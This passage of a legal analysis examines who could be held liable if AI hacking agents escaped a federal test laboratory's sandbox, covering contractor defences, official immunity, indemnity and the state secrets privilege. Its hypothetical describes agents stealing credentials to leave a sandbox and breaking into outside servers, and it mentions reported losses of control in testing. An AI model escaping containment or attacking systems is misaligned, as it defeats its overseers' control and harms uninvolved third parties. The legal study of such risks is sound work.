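Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion drew on the FTCA's exception for discretionary functions. Choosing a military design involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits back to the government through higher prices. Requiring approval and conformity ensures that an official considered the design feature. The duty to warn exists because a supplier might otherwise hide a risk to protect its contract.

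The defence has limits. If an official orders a standard helicopter by model number, the government has no real interest in which way the hatch opens. If an order for an air conditioner specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer is still subject to state safety law.

Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that approval might be a "rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. The Fifth Circuit partly met this objection in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989) by requiring officials to actually review the design. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) still listed manufacturers' immunity as one obstacle to holding anyone liable for fully autonomous weapons.

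### Contractors in combat

Lower courts built a much wider defence on *Boyle*. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), Iraqis held at Abu Ghraib prison sued the companies that supplied interpreters and interrogators. The D.C. Circuit threw out their state-law claims. It held that people cannot bring tort claims over a contractor's wartime work if the contractor is integrated into combat activities under military command. The FTCA's combat exception protects only the government, but the court inferred from it that Congress wanted to keep tort law off the battlefield altogether.

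The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (April 2026). Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Base rules required Fluor to keep him in "constant view" whenever he left his work site. The Army found that he had borrowed tools he did not need for his job, used them to build a bomb, and gone undetected for nearly an hour before he set it off. Five people died. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, was permanently injured. Hencely could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor for negligence.

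Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, held that federal law does not block a negligence suit against a military contractor when the government neither ordered nor authorized the contractor's conduct. To block a suit, even one arising in a war zone, the contractor must show that the plaintiff is really challenging the military's own decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone Are Not Preempted* (2026) concludes that the ruling displaces the D.C. Circuit's test and a similar one in the Third Circuit.

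An AI contractor that promised to monitor its agents constantly and then ignored the alerts would be in much the same position as Fluor. *Hencely* would be less useful to the relatives of people killed in an AI-assisted strike. If a commander knew the model's error rate and chose to use the model anyway, the relatives' suit would challenge a military decision and probably fail. They would have a stronger case if the developer had failed to update the model's maps as its contract required.

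Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the Army, so a jury would end up judging military decisions anyway. That is a serious problem for AI targeting, where software recommends a target and an officer approves it. Flawed training data or emergent behaviour can also make it hard to tell whether the state or the commander is responsible for an error, according to *AI Defense Contracts and the Legal Limits of Autonomous Weapons* in the University of Miami International and Comparative Law Review. Each side at trial would have an incentive to blame the other.

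Three other Abu Ghraib detainees sued the interrogation contractor CACI and came much closer to being paid. According to the Fourth Circuit's March 2026 opinion in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, they alleged that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners for questioning, not that the interrogators had physically abused them. A jury awarded each of them $14 million in November 2024, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict.

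The plaintiffs had dropped their ordinary tort claims and relied only on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law on foreigners' claims for violations of international law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges may not create new claims under that statute. In August the Fourth Circuit reversed the $42 million judgment, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) recounts, but it did not hold that contractors are immune. Future plaintiffs in this position would have to use state or foreign tort law, the route that *Hencely* has partly reopened.

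### Does *Boyle* fit a trained model?

*Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2025) raises a general doubt about a defence that dates from 1988. A trained model fits the defence particularly badly because nobody writes down its behaviour in advance. Developers choose the data, the training method and the tests, and training then sets the billions of numerical weights that determine what the model does.

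A plaintiff would compare the model to the air conditioner, because the agency asked for agents that find software flaws at a certain rate and left the method to the developer. A case about flooding in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina supports this argument. The Army Corps of Engineers had hired a contractor whose work included refilling excavations near a floodwall, and residents blamed that work for the flood. In 2010 the Fifth Circuit denied the contractor the government contractor defence because the specifications were not reasonably precise. A target score on a hacking test could surely be too imprecise as well.

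The developer would reply that a specification describes a design without listing everything it will do. The agency may have approved the training data, the reward signal, the removal of safeguards and the tools the agents could use. *Boyle* does not require officials to have drawn up the design themselves. In *Harduvel v. General Dynamics* (1989), the Eleventh Circuit applied the defence after an F-16 pilot died in a crash that his widow blamed on chafed wiring. The court treated the chafing as a risk of the complex design the Air Force had approved, rather than as a manufacturing error. A court could likewise treat the agents' tendency to escape as a risk of the approved design.

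The developer has the better argument about features the agency chose. If officials ordered a model without the usual refusals, the developer should not be liable for the model's failure to refuse. The developer has almost no argument if the agency bought the standard commercial model, which is like the stock helicopter in *Boyle*. The plaintiff probably has the better argument about behaviour that nobody asked for, such as stealing credentials to leave a sandbox, because under *Hencely*, *Boyle* covers only what the government directed.

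More detailed specifications would not necessarily help the developer. If the contract requires agents to stay inside the test environment, agents that leave it do not meet the specification. A developer's lawyers would therefore prefer a contract that describes the training in great detail and promises little about behaviour.

The duty to warn depends on what the developer knew. Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame* argues that designers cannot foresee how a learning system will act in use, because its behaviour depends partly on later experience. Even if that is right, and a developer cannot say which server its agents will attack, it can still know that they sometimes escape. A developer with a record like OpenAI's, of more than 80 losses of control in testing, would have to disclose that record, unless federal evaluators had already seen the same results.

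*Boyle* also gives developers an incentive to test less. Scalia wanted to stop suppliers from hiding risks, but the duty to disclose covers only risks they know about, and less testing reveals fewer risks. A duty to disclose what a reasonable developer would have discovered would solve this problem, but *Boyle* does not impose one.

### Getting the government to pay

A contractor that loses in court may be able to recover the money from the government. Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute on defence contracting, allows the President to authorize contract terms that other laws would forbid. Executive Order 10789 uses that power to let agencies indemnify contractors, or promise to cover their losses. The contract must define the risk as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The promise can cover the contractor's own negligence and can exceed the money Congress has appropriated. It does not cover losses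 that insurance pays, or losses from wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's principal officials.

The order is not limited to explosives or radiation, so an agency could probably list the escape of AI agents as an unusually hazardous risk. The developer would have to ask for that protection beforehand. Two makers of Agent Orange, the herbicide used in Vietnam, contributed to a $180 million settlement with veterans and then asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) because the government had never promised to reimburse them.

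Indemnity would help the hacked company collect a large judgment but would also weaken the contractor's financial incentive to prevent escapes. Demand for indemnity may grow. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were preparing to reconsider risk and pricing after *Hencely*.

### Suing officials for ordinary wrongs

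Federal officers were once personally liable for their mistakes. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for damages after he seized a Danish ship on orders that went beyond what Congress had allowed.

The Westfall Act of 1988 ended personal suits against federal employees for ordinary torts. When someone sues an employee for negligence or trespass, the Attorney General can certify that the employee was acting within the scope of the job. The United States then replaces the employee as defendant, and the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) applies with all its exceptions. If an exception defeats the claim, the plaintiff cannot go back to suing the employee. The Supreme Court held this in *United States v. Smith* (1991), where a family blamed an Army doctor in Italy for injuries to their baby. The family could not sue the doctor even though the FTCA barred their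 claim against the government because the injury happened abroad.

A judge can review the certification, but an engineer who misconfigures a sandbox is plainly doing the job, however badly.

The Westfall Act does not apply to claims under federal statutes that allow suits against individuals. One such statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue over certain unauthorized access to computers. It excludes claims for negligent software design and exempts lawfully authorized intelligence and law enforcement activity, so the hacked company would have to show that an official intentionally sent the agents in without lawful authority.

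### Constitutional claims

The Westfall Act's immunity also doesn't cover claims that an official violated the Constitution, but no statute gives people a general right to sue federal officials for such violations. The Supreme Court created a limited right in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), after federal agents searched a man's home and arrested him without a warrant. The Court extended that right in 1979 and 1980 and has refused to extend it since.

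In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Court refused to allow an excessive force claim by an innkeeper near the Canadian border, who said a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground. Under *Egbert*, a judge must dismiss a case that differs meaningfully from the three early ones if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to create a remedy. In *Goldey v. Fields* (2025), the Court applied the same approach to a prisoner who accused federal guards of beating him. National security is a standard reason for leaving the matter to Congress, so a claim that an AI agent unlawfully searched a company's servers would almost certainly fail.

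If a claim survived, the official would plead qualified immunity. Under *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), officials owe damages only if they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known about. The hacked company could cite old rules against searching business records without a warrant. The official would reply that no earlier decision dealt with software that entered a server on its own.

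A contractor's employees have less legal protection than federal employees. The Westfall Act does not cover them, so a plaintiff can sue them for ordinary negligence. Their qualified immunity is uncertain. The Supreme Court denied it to guards at a private prison in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997) but granted it in *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) to a private lawyer whom a city had hired for an investigation. An engineer working on contract inside a federal team seems closer to the lawyer than to the guards.

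### The President

The President has the strongest protection. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force analyst, lost his job after telling Congress about cost overruns on a transport plane. In his case, *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a President never owes damages for acts within the "outer perimeter" of official responsibility. A President who personally ordered the agents into the company's servers as part of a security operation would owe the company no damages, even after leaving office.

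*Trump v. United States* (2024) added protection from criminal prosecution. A former President has absolute immunity for exercising core constitutional powers, such as granting pardons, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Prosecutors can overcome that presumption only by showing that the case would not intrude on the executive branch's authority and functions. Unofficial acts have no protection. The Court did not settle whether all military orders count as core powers. It forbade judges to examine a President's motives when deciding whether an act was official, so evidence that a President ordered the use of a government AI project against a political rival would not by itself make the order unofficial.

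Officials and contractors who carried out the order do not share this immunity. But the Justice Department decides whether to bring federal charges, and the President can pardon the people involved.

### Two laboratories compared

The hacked company is usually better off if a contractor ran the laboratory:

| | Government-staffed laboratory | Contractor-run laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Main defendant | The United States | The contractor |
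| Basis of liability | An employee's negligent or wrongful act | Negligence, and possibly strict liability |
| Main defence | The decision was a policy choice | The government ordered or approved it |
| Trial | A judge, with no punitive damages | Often a jury, with punitive damages possible |
| Engineers | The United States replaces them | The company can sue them |
| Who pays | The Treasury | The contractor or its insurer, unless indemnified |

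California's law barring defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy would apply directly to the contractor. Someone injured abroad, such as the owner of a server in Frankfurt, could also sue the contractor, because the FTCA's bar on claims for foreign injuries protects only the government.

These advantages disappear if the agency gave detailed instructions and the contractor followed them. Suppose officials deliberately approved a risky network connection to make the test more realistic. The government would call that a policy choice, the contractor would rely on *Yearsley*, and the company suing them might recover from neither. Its claim against the contractor would be much stronger if the agency had ordered the connection closed and the contractor had left it open.

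California would gain less than the company would if a contractor ran the laboratory. *Hencely* confirms that states can generally regulate federal contractors like other businesses. But the Supreme Court held in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) that states cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility, even one run by a contractor, unless Congress clearly authorizes the regulation. The state probably still couldn't get an order changing the tests at a site like Sandia.

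Congress could also bar suits against contractors, as it did for nuclear weapons testing. A 1984 law turned suits against the testing contractors into suits against the United States. Veterans and test-site workers challenged the law, but the Ninth Circuit upheld it in 1987 and then dismissed their claims because the government's decisions about the tests were discretionary.

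## The state secrets privilege: when evidence or a whole case is removed

A hacked company that overcomes sovereign immunity, or sues a contractor that has none, still has to prove what went wrong inside the laboratory. The government holds most of the evidence and can try to keep it out of court by claiming the state secrets privilege.

The name "state secrets privilege" covers two separate rules. The Totten bar ends a suit whose subject is itself secret, before anyone argues about evidence. The Reynolds privilege removes particular evidence, and the suit continues if it can proceed without that evidence.

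### Secret agreements

William Lloyd's estate claimed that he had agreed with President Lincoln in 1861 to spy behind Confederate lines for $200 a month, but was paid only his expenses. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court dismissed the claim. It reasoned that both parties to a secret service contract must have understood that they could never talk about it, so a lawsuit would itself breach the contract. The Court applied the same rule in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005) to a couple who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War.

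*The State Secrets Privilege*, a Congressional Research Service report (Elsea and Liu, 2022), describes how the Supreme Court extended the rule beyond spies to defence contracts in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). The Navy had cancelled a stealth aircraft, declared the two contractors in default and demanded back about $1.35 billion. The contractors blamed the government for withholding what it knew about stealth technology. No court could settle that dispute without examining stealth secrets, so the justices refused to rule for either side. They left the parties "where they stood when they knocked on the courthouse door" and said that companies accept this risk when they sign secret contracts.

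An AI developer could end up in the same position if an agency canceled its contract because a model failed a classified test, and the developer replied that officials had withheld the data needed to pass. If neither side gets a ruling, whoever holds the money keeps it, so a cautious developer would insist on payment in advance. The Court limited its decision to contract disputes in which secrecy hides too many facts for a reliable judgment. A developer whose models the government had seized could argue that it never accepted the risk of being left without a ruling.

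The Court has used *Totten* against outsiders at least once, so it might apply to the hacked company even though the company has no contract with the laboratory. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), local groups wanted the Navy to assess the environmental effects of storing nuclear weapons at a base on Oahu. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there. The Court cited *Totten* and held that no judge could examine whether the Navy had complied with the environmental law. California could get the same answer if it demanded a safety assessment of an AI programme that officials refuse to acknowledge.

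### The widows' case

Most disputes concern the narrower privilege, which took its modern form in the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The case arose from the crash of a B-29 bomber at Waycross, Georgia, on 6 October 1948. An engine caught fire while the plane was testing secret electronic equipment, and the crash killed three of the four civilian observers aboard and six of the nine crew.

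The observers' widows sued the government under the FTCA. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and for the statements of the three surviving crew members. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to show him the documents so that he could decide whether they were secret. It refused, so he treated negligence as proved and awarded damages. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment and set out how courts should handle such a claim:

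1. The head of the department that controls the information must claim the privilege formally, "after actual personal consideration". A private party can neither claim it nor waive it.
2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that ought to stay secret for the sake of national security.
3. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look. If the circumstances alone show the danger, the judge should not insist on seeing the document, even in private.
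4. Once the judge accepts the claim, the protection is absolute. No need, however great, outweighs it.

The widows lost mainly at the third step. The Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew testify about anything unclassified. Nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused the crash, so the justices thought the widows could prove their case from that testimony and should have accepted the offer. They upheld the privilege without reading the report.

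The first step rarely stops the government, though it sounds demanding. In *Fazaga v. FBI*, a 2024 ruling that the Supreme Court has since vacated for other reasons, the Ninth Circuit accepted a claim from an Attorney General who had considered "the matter" but had not said that he had reviewed the underlying files. An official may claim the privilege over whole categories of information. It is hard to see how anyone could do otherwise for an AI project that produces millions of pages of agent logs.

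Judges can try to separate secret from harmless material by blacking out parts of a document. Intelligence agencies often respond with the mosaic theory, the argument that an adversary can piece together a secret from harmless-looking facts. Some courts accept this argument and refuse to order any separation, because a judge cannot know which pieces the adversary already has.

### What the accident report contained

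The widows eventually settled for less than the trial judge had awarded. The Air Force later declassified the report, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the dead observers found it on the internet. It contained very little about the secret equipment, but it recorded that the bomber had been unsafe to fly because the Air Force had not made engine changes that its own technical orders required to prevent fires. A plaintiff now needs this kind of proof, that officials broke a specific, mandatory order, to get past the FTCA's exception for policy choices.

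The families accused the government of deceiving the Supreme Court. Elsea and Liu recount that a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed their new suit in 2004, partly because the report might have revealed developments in Air Force engineering. The Third Circuit agreed in 2005 that the Air Force's original statements could reasonably be read as truthful. The Ninth Circuit was much harsher in 2024, writing that the modern privilege rested on a government "misrepresentation".

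The Third Circuit may well have been right that nobody committed fraud. The Soviet Union was flying its own copy of the B-29 at the time, and its engineers would have been interested in reports of engine faults. But if so, an honest official can treat an account of careless maintenance as a military secret, and could do the same with an account of a carelessly maintained AI sandbox.

### Three ways to lose the whole case

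In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the Ninth Circuit listed three situations in which the Reynolds privilege ends a case altogether.

**The plaintiff cannot prove the claim.** In May 1987, Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The estate of one of them sued the manufacturers of the ship's weapons systems, including Phalanx, an automated anti-missile gun. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit because the estate could not show a defect without secret information about how the systems worked. The case is probably the closest precedent for a suit over a military AI system that failed.

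A court can dismiss a case when the privilege would deprive the defendant of a valid defence. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a job applicant had some evidence that the FBI had rejected him because of his father's politics. The judges read the FBI's secret explanation in private and found that the real reason was unrelated to his father. They dismissed the case because a jury that could not hear the explanation might have reached a conclusion the judges knew to be false.

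Courts disagree about how certain the judge must be that the hidden defence would work. The D.C. Circuit held in *In re Sealed Case* (2007) that the defence must be "meritorious and not merely plausible". The First Circuit, in *Sakab Saudi Holding v. Aljabri* (2023), asked only whether the defendants could properly defend themselves without the secret evidence, and the Fourth Circuit takes a similar view. A federal laboratory can nearly always say that it had a reasonable sandbox but that secrecy prevents it from describing it. To have the case dismissed in Washington, a judge would have to examine the evidence and find that the government should win, whereas the laboratory's statement might be enough in the Fourth Circuit. That circuit covers Maryland and Virginia, where the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the Pentagon have their headquarters.

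**Any trial would risk disclosure.** In *Jeppesen*, five men said the CIA had secretly flown them abroad for torture and that Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, had planned the flights. The government, which was not a defendant, intervened and claimed the privilege. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case 6–5. The majority assumed the men might be able to prove their claims with public evidence, but it saw no safe way to hold a trial because the company's defence and the questioning of witnesses would repeatedly risk revealing secrets about the CIA's methods and partners.

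*Jeppesen* removes much of the advantage of suing a contractor. After *Hencely v. Fluor*, a contractor's best defence is that the government ordered its conduct, but in a classified programme those orders are secret. A contractor that cannot show them to a jury can argue that the judge must dismiss the case because secrecy has deprived it of a valid defence. If the judge agrees, the company suing it loses without learning whether the orders existed.

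The Ninth Circuit said that such dismissals should be rare. Three years earlier, Chesney had told the same court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Robert M. Chesney in Support of Reversal* (2007) that dismissal was a frequent result of claiming the privilege. Both can be true, because the cases in which the government claims the privilege often centre on a secret.

### Public knowledge and official secrets

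A fact can be widely reported and still count as a state secret. Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo prisoner whom the CIA had tortured, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a criminal investigation in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him there, and a former Polish president had acknowledged a CIA site, but the US government had never confirmed this.

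In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court upheld the privilege. The majority reasoned that press reports and foreign judgments leave some doubt, whereas testimony from insiders would amount to confirmation by the CIA itself and make foreign intelligence services trust the agency less. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented, objecting to judges being "ignorant as judges of what we know to be true as citizens". The majority did not say how much deference officials deserve in general, or when a judge should examine the evidence to separate the secret parts.

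A leak about a government AI project may therefore not help anyone in court. Even if reporters published the programme's name and the address of its data centre, the hacked company still could not make the developer's engineers confirm either.

Two long lawsuits about NSA surveillance show how much public evidence a plaintiff can have and still lose. In one, Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, challenged the NSA's searches of internet traffic on cables entering and leaving the country. The government had officially acknowledged the programme. Wikimedia's expert concluded from public documents and the way the internet works that the NSA must be copying some of the foundation's enormous traffic. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit found this evidence strong enough to justify a trial on whether the NSA had copied Wikimedia's messages. It dismissed the case anyway, because the government might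 have had a defence, for example that its equipment filtered out Wikimedia's traffic, that it could not present without revealing how the equipment worked.

In *Jewel v. NSA*, AT&T customers who sued in 2008 had documents and testimony from Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, about a room in San Francisco to which the company sent copies of internet traffic. The trial judge examined classified evidence in private and ruled in 2019 that deciding whether the NSA had touched these customers' data would expose secrets. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2021, ruling that the customers lacked standing because they had not offered enough evidence of their own injury, a problem that secrecy often creates. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

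The outcome in Wikimedia's case is harder to justify than the one in *Jewel*, because it required showing only that the government could have raised the filtering defence, not that the defence was true.

### The surveillance statute's procedure

Congress has sometimes told judges how to handle secret evidence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, for example, covers electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes. Under the Act, if the Attorney General swears that disclosure would harm national security, a judge reviews the surveillance application in private, without the other side present, and decides whether the surveillance was lawful.

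Three Muslim men in Southern California hoped this procedure would save their case. They alleged that between 2006 and 2007 the FBI had paid an informant, Craig Monteilh, to record people in mosques because of their religion. The FBI said its investigation, Operation Flex, had focused on fewer than 25 people it had reason to suspect, and claimed the privilege over its reasons for suspecting them. The Ninth Circuit held that the statutory procedure replaced the privilege. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the statute does not mention the privilege and the two can operate together.

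Elsea and Liu expect the same reasoning to apply to other statutes that let judges see classified evidence in private. If Congress set up a government AI project and told judges to review its test records in private, officials could probably still claim the privilege unless the law plainly said otherwise.

The justices left open whether the men's case had to be dismissed. In December 2024, considering the case for a second time, the Ninth Circuit ruled that it did not have to be dismissed yet. It required the trial judge to examine the secret evidence and decide whether the government's defence would succeed, and it suggested using aids such as unclassified summaries and a court-appointed expert with a security clearance. The Justice Department's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* called this a contradiction, arguing that the privilege exists to keep evidence out of a case, so a judge cannot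 use the same evidence to decide who should win.

Monteilh then took back his story, saying that he had organized the lawsuit as revenge after the FBI let him go to prison and that at least half of what he had said in earlier declarations was lies. In April 2026 the Supreme Court vacated the 2024 ruling and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider these developments, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026). The justices did not say when a defence that must stay secret ends a case, so the appeals courts remain divided.

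The men's trouble also shows the danger of relying on one insider. A company that built its case on an engineer who had left a secret AI project could lose the lawsuit if the engineer changed sides, and the privilege would block most of the evidence that might confirm the original account.

### Two judges who refused to dismiss

Gulet Mohamed, an American teenager from Virginia, found in 2011 that he could not fly home from Kuwait, where officials had beaten him, as The Intercept's *Judge Says Government Can’t Use State Secrets to Toss No Fly List* (2014) reports. He sued over the no-fly list, and the Attorney General claimed the state secrets privilege and asked for dismissal. Judge Anthony Trenga insisted on seeing the documents himself. The government objected that he was applying the privilege to individual items of evidence instead of considering the lawsuit as a whole, according to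 the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Views State Secrets Too Narrowly, Govt Says*. Trenga refused to dismiss the case in October 2014. He ruled against Mohamed in 2017 because he found the list's revised appeal procedures lawful, not because of the privilege.

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, won her suit against the government even though it claimed the state secrets privilege over evidence in the case. Police had arrested her at San Francisco airport in 2005 because her name was on the no-fly list. The government fought the suit for years, but Judge William Alsup held a trial in December 2013, closing the courtroom for parts of it. It emerged that an FBI agent had misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes.

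Both plaintiffs could describe their injury without relying on any secret, and both were challenging an official list whose existence nobody denied. A company excluded from federal contracts by a secret AI risk score, or a traveller wrongly flagged by a government model, would be in a similar position, but the company hacked by an unacknowledged programme would not.

### Claims in 2025 and 2026

The Federalist Society's *State Secrets Privilege* notes that the government has continued to invoke the privilege, including in *J.G.G. v. Trump* in March 2025. Judge James Boasberg had asked about the timing of flights that took Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador, to find out whether officials had defied his order to stop the flights. Much of the flight data was already public, but under *Zubaydah* that alone does not defeat the privilege.

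No publicly reported claim of the privilege in 2025 or 2026 appears to concern an advanced AI system. The closest case is a patent and copyright suit over "object-based identification software", which the government defeated by invoking the privilege, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*. Such software may or may not use AI.

The public record is also incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Some State Secrets Cases Are a Secret, Govt Says* reports that government lawyers admitted officials had occasionally claimed the privilege without ever revealing it publicly. They said this in a defamation suit that Victor Restis, a Greek businessman, had brought against United Against Nuclear Iran, a private campaign group. The government was not a party and would not say which agency wanted the secret kept. The judge dismissed the suit in 2015.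 Someone suing an AI developer over an ordinary commercial product could have their case dismissed in the same way if the product shared training data or code with a classified one.

### What the hacked company could prove

If the company sues over an escape from the imagined federal laboratory, it must show that a person was careless and that this led to the break-in.

| Evidence | Likely to be secret? | Why the company might want it |
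|---|---|---|
| The existence of the programme | Only if officials have never acknowledged it | To show who broke in |
| The model's weights | Almost certainly | It rarely needs them |
| The laboratory's logs | Mostly, because they show attack methods | To show that staff missed warnings |
| Test results from before the escape | Mostly, because they show capabilities | To show that staff could foresee an escape |
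| The sandbox rules | Perhaps not | To show that staff broke a binding rule |
| The accident investigation | In large part | To show the cause |

The model weights are the project's most valuable secret, but they matter least as evidence because nobody could tell from billions of numbers whether a technician had been careless.

If officials have never acknowledged the programme, the case is almost certainly over. The company's server logs show that someone broke in, and perhaps that the intruder behaved like an AI agent. Connecting the intruder to the laboratory would require the kind of confirmation that the Supreme Court refused to allow in *Zubaydah*.

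If the programme is public, the company has a chance, though a worse one than the widows had. An engine fire caused the plane crash in their case and the secret equipment was only cargo, whereas in an AI escape the secret equipment itself does the damage. To explain how the agents got out, a witness might have to describe what they can do, which flaw they found and which defences failed to stop them, all of which would be valuable to an adversary.

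The company should therefore build its case on ordinary operational failures. It can ask whether the test machine was connected to the public internet, whether a rule forbade the connection, how long an alert went unanswered, and who was on shift. A judge could let a technician answer these questions without mentioning the model. The company can use public incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in in place of much of the missing test data.

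The company could also try *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets a court infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen when people take care. Nobody has enough experience of sandboxes to say whether escapes normally involve carelessness. Even if the judge accepted the inference, the laboratory would say that the evidence rebutting it is classified. The outcome might then depend on which appeals court's version of the valid defence rule applied.

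The company's chance of reaching trial may depend mainly on whether the sandbox rules are classified. If they are not, the company can compare them with the staff's testimony. If they are, it would need a judge who, like Trenga, is willing to examine them.

### The argument over the privilege

The best argument for the privilege is that some disclosures would be disastrous and irreversible. From a list of the tests that a hacking agent failed, an adversary could learn which defences work. The Justice Department says that even showing such material to a judge in private creates a serious risk, and it ties the privilege to the President's constitutional duty to protect the country. On this view, judges cannot tell which harmless-looking detail would reveal a secret to a foreign analyst who combined it with other information. The government also does not use the privilege only to protect itself.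 In Restis's case, its lawyers said they wanted only to prevent harm to national security.

The worry that a judge who privately inspects secret evidence might leak it is less convincing. Federal judges already read classified files when they approve surveillance and try espionage cases. The risk that a judge would leak a laboratory's accident report is surely small compared with the risk of a leak from the many officials and contractors who already have it.

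Critics say that the privilege hides wrongdoing. The accident report and Ibrahim's form are good evidence that it can hide mistakes, whatever the officials intended. The Ninth Circuit attributed the problem to a conflict of interest. The government is the defendant and also holds the secrets, so even honest lawyers may overestimate the danger of disclosure.

In 2009, the Justice Department adopted a policy that requires the Attorney General's approval to invoke the privilege and forbids using it to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Private Lawsuit Jeopardizes State Secrets, US Says* found that the policy had little visible effect. The policy also leaves the conflict of interest unresolved, because it relies on the government to police itself.

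Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar who wrote a book on the *Reynolds* case, argues that the justices would have done better to inspect the report or let the widows' award stand, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security*. The second option would suit AI accidents well, because the government would keep its secret and pay the victim. But anyone with a vague grievance against a secret programme could win by demanding a document that officials will never release. A judge could reduce that risk by first requiring some independent proof of injury, such as the hacked company's server logs.

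### The reform bills

Congress considered something close to this. Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter introduced the State Secrets Protection Act in 2008, and members of the House introduced similar bills. Under the Senate version:

- A judge would have to read the disputed evidence rather than rely on an official's description of it.
- Plaintiffs would normally get a chance to gather unclassified evidence before any dismissal.
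- Where possible, the government would have to supply a substitute, such as a summary or an admission of the relevant fact. If it refused an order to do so in a suit against the United States, it would lose on that point.
- A judge could still dismiss a claim if no substitute was possible and the missing evidence would substantially impair a valid defence.

Fisher, in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, told senators that the bill was "very thoughtful" and that Congress was the right body to write the rules. Attorney General Michael Mukasey opposed it, arguing that it would move judgments about national security from the executive to judges. He also doubted that Congress could restrict a privilege rooted in the Constitution. Committees approved versions in 2008 and 2009, but neither chamber passed one.

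Mukasey's constitutional objection remains unresolved, and the Supreme Court avoided the question in *Fazaga*. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, argues that judges created the privilege as ordinary common law, which Congress can change by statute. The objection seems overstated for a bill like this one, which would let officials keep a document secret if they accepted the consequences in court. It would be stronger against a law that ordered them to give the document to the plaintiff.

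Under the Senate bill, a judge would read the laboratory's accident investigation and might order a one-line substitute for it, such as "Staff did not respond to four alerts over two days." That sentence would reveal nothing about the model but might be enough for the hacked company to prove negligence.

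## Classification: secrecy that stops a suit before it starts

The state secrets privilege matters only after somebody has sued. Classification starts earlier, when an official marks a document, and can keep people from ever learning that they have a case.

Most classification rules come from the President, not Congress. Judge Gregory Katsas's 2024 opinion in *Lee v. Garland* summarizes them. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, a designated official can classify information after identifying damage to national security that its release could reasonably cause. For Top Secret, the highest of three levels, the damage must be "exceptionally grave". The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. It forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the people most likely to object rarely see the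 document.

A classification mark does not decide anything in court, so if the hacked company sued and asked for a laboratory's Top Secret accident report, the government would still have to claim the state secrets privilege. The government would not have to claim it if nobody got far enough to ask for the report.

### People who cannot show an injury

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The plaintiffs regularly spoke to people abroad whom the government would probably want to monitor. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they had no standing. It held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on five guesses:

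1. The government would target their contacts.
2. It would use this law rather than some other power.
3. The secret surveillance court would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. It would pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations.

Some of the plaintiffs had begun flying abroad to talk in person. The Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), it had already ruled out suits by people whose only injury was that fear of Army surveillance discouraged them from speaking.

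Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the surveillance was as likely as most future events that people confidently predict. The Court has since said that a "substantial risk" of injury can also be enough, but a plaintiff still needs facts to show it.

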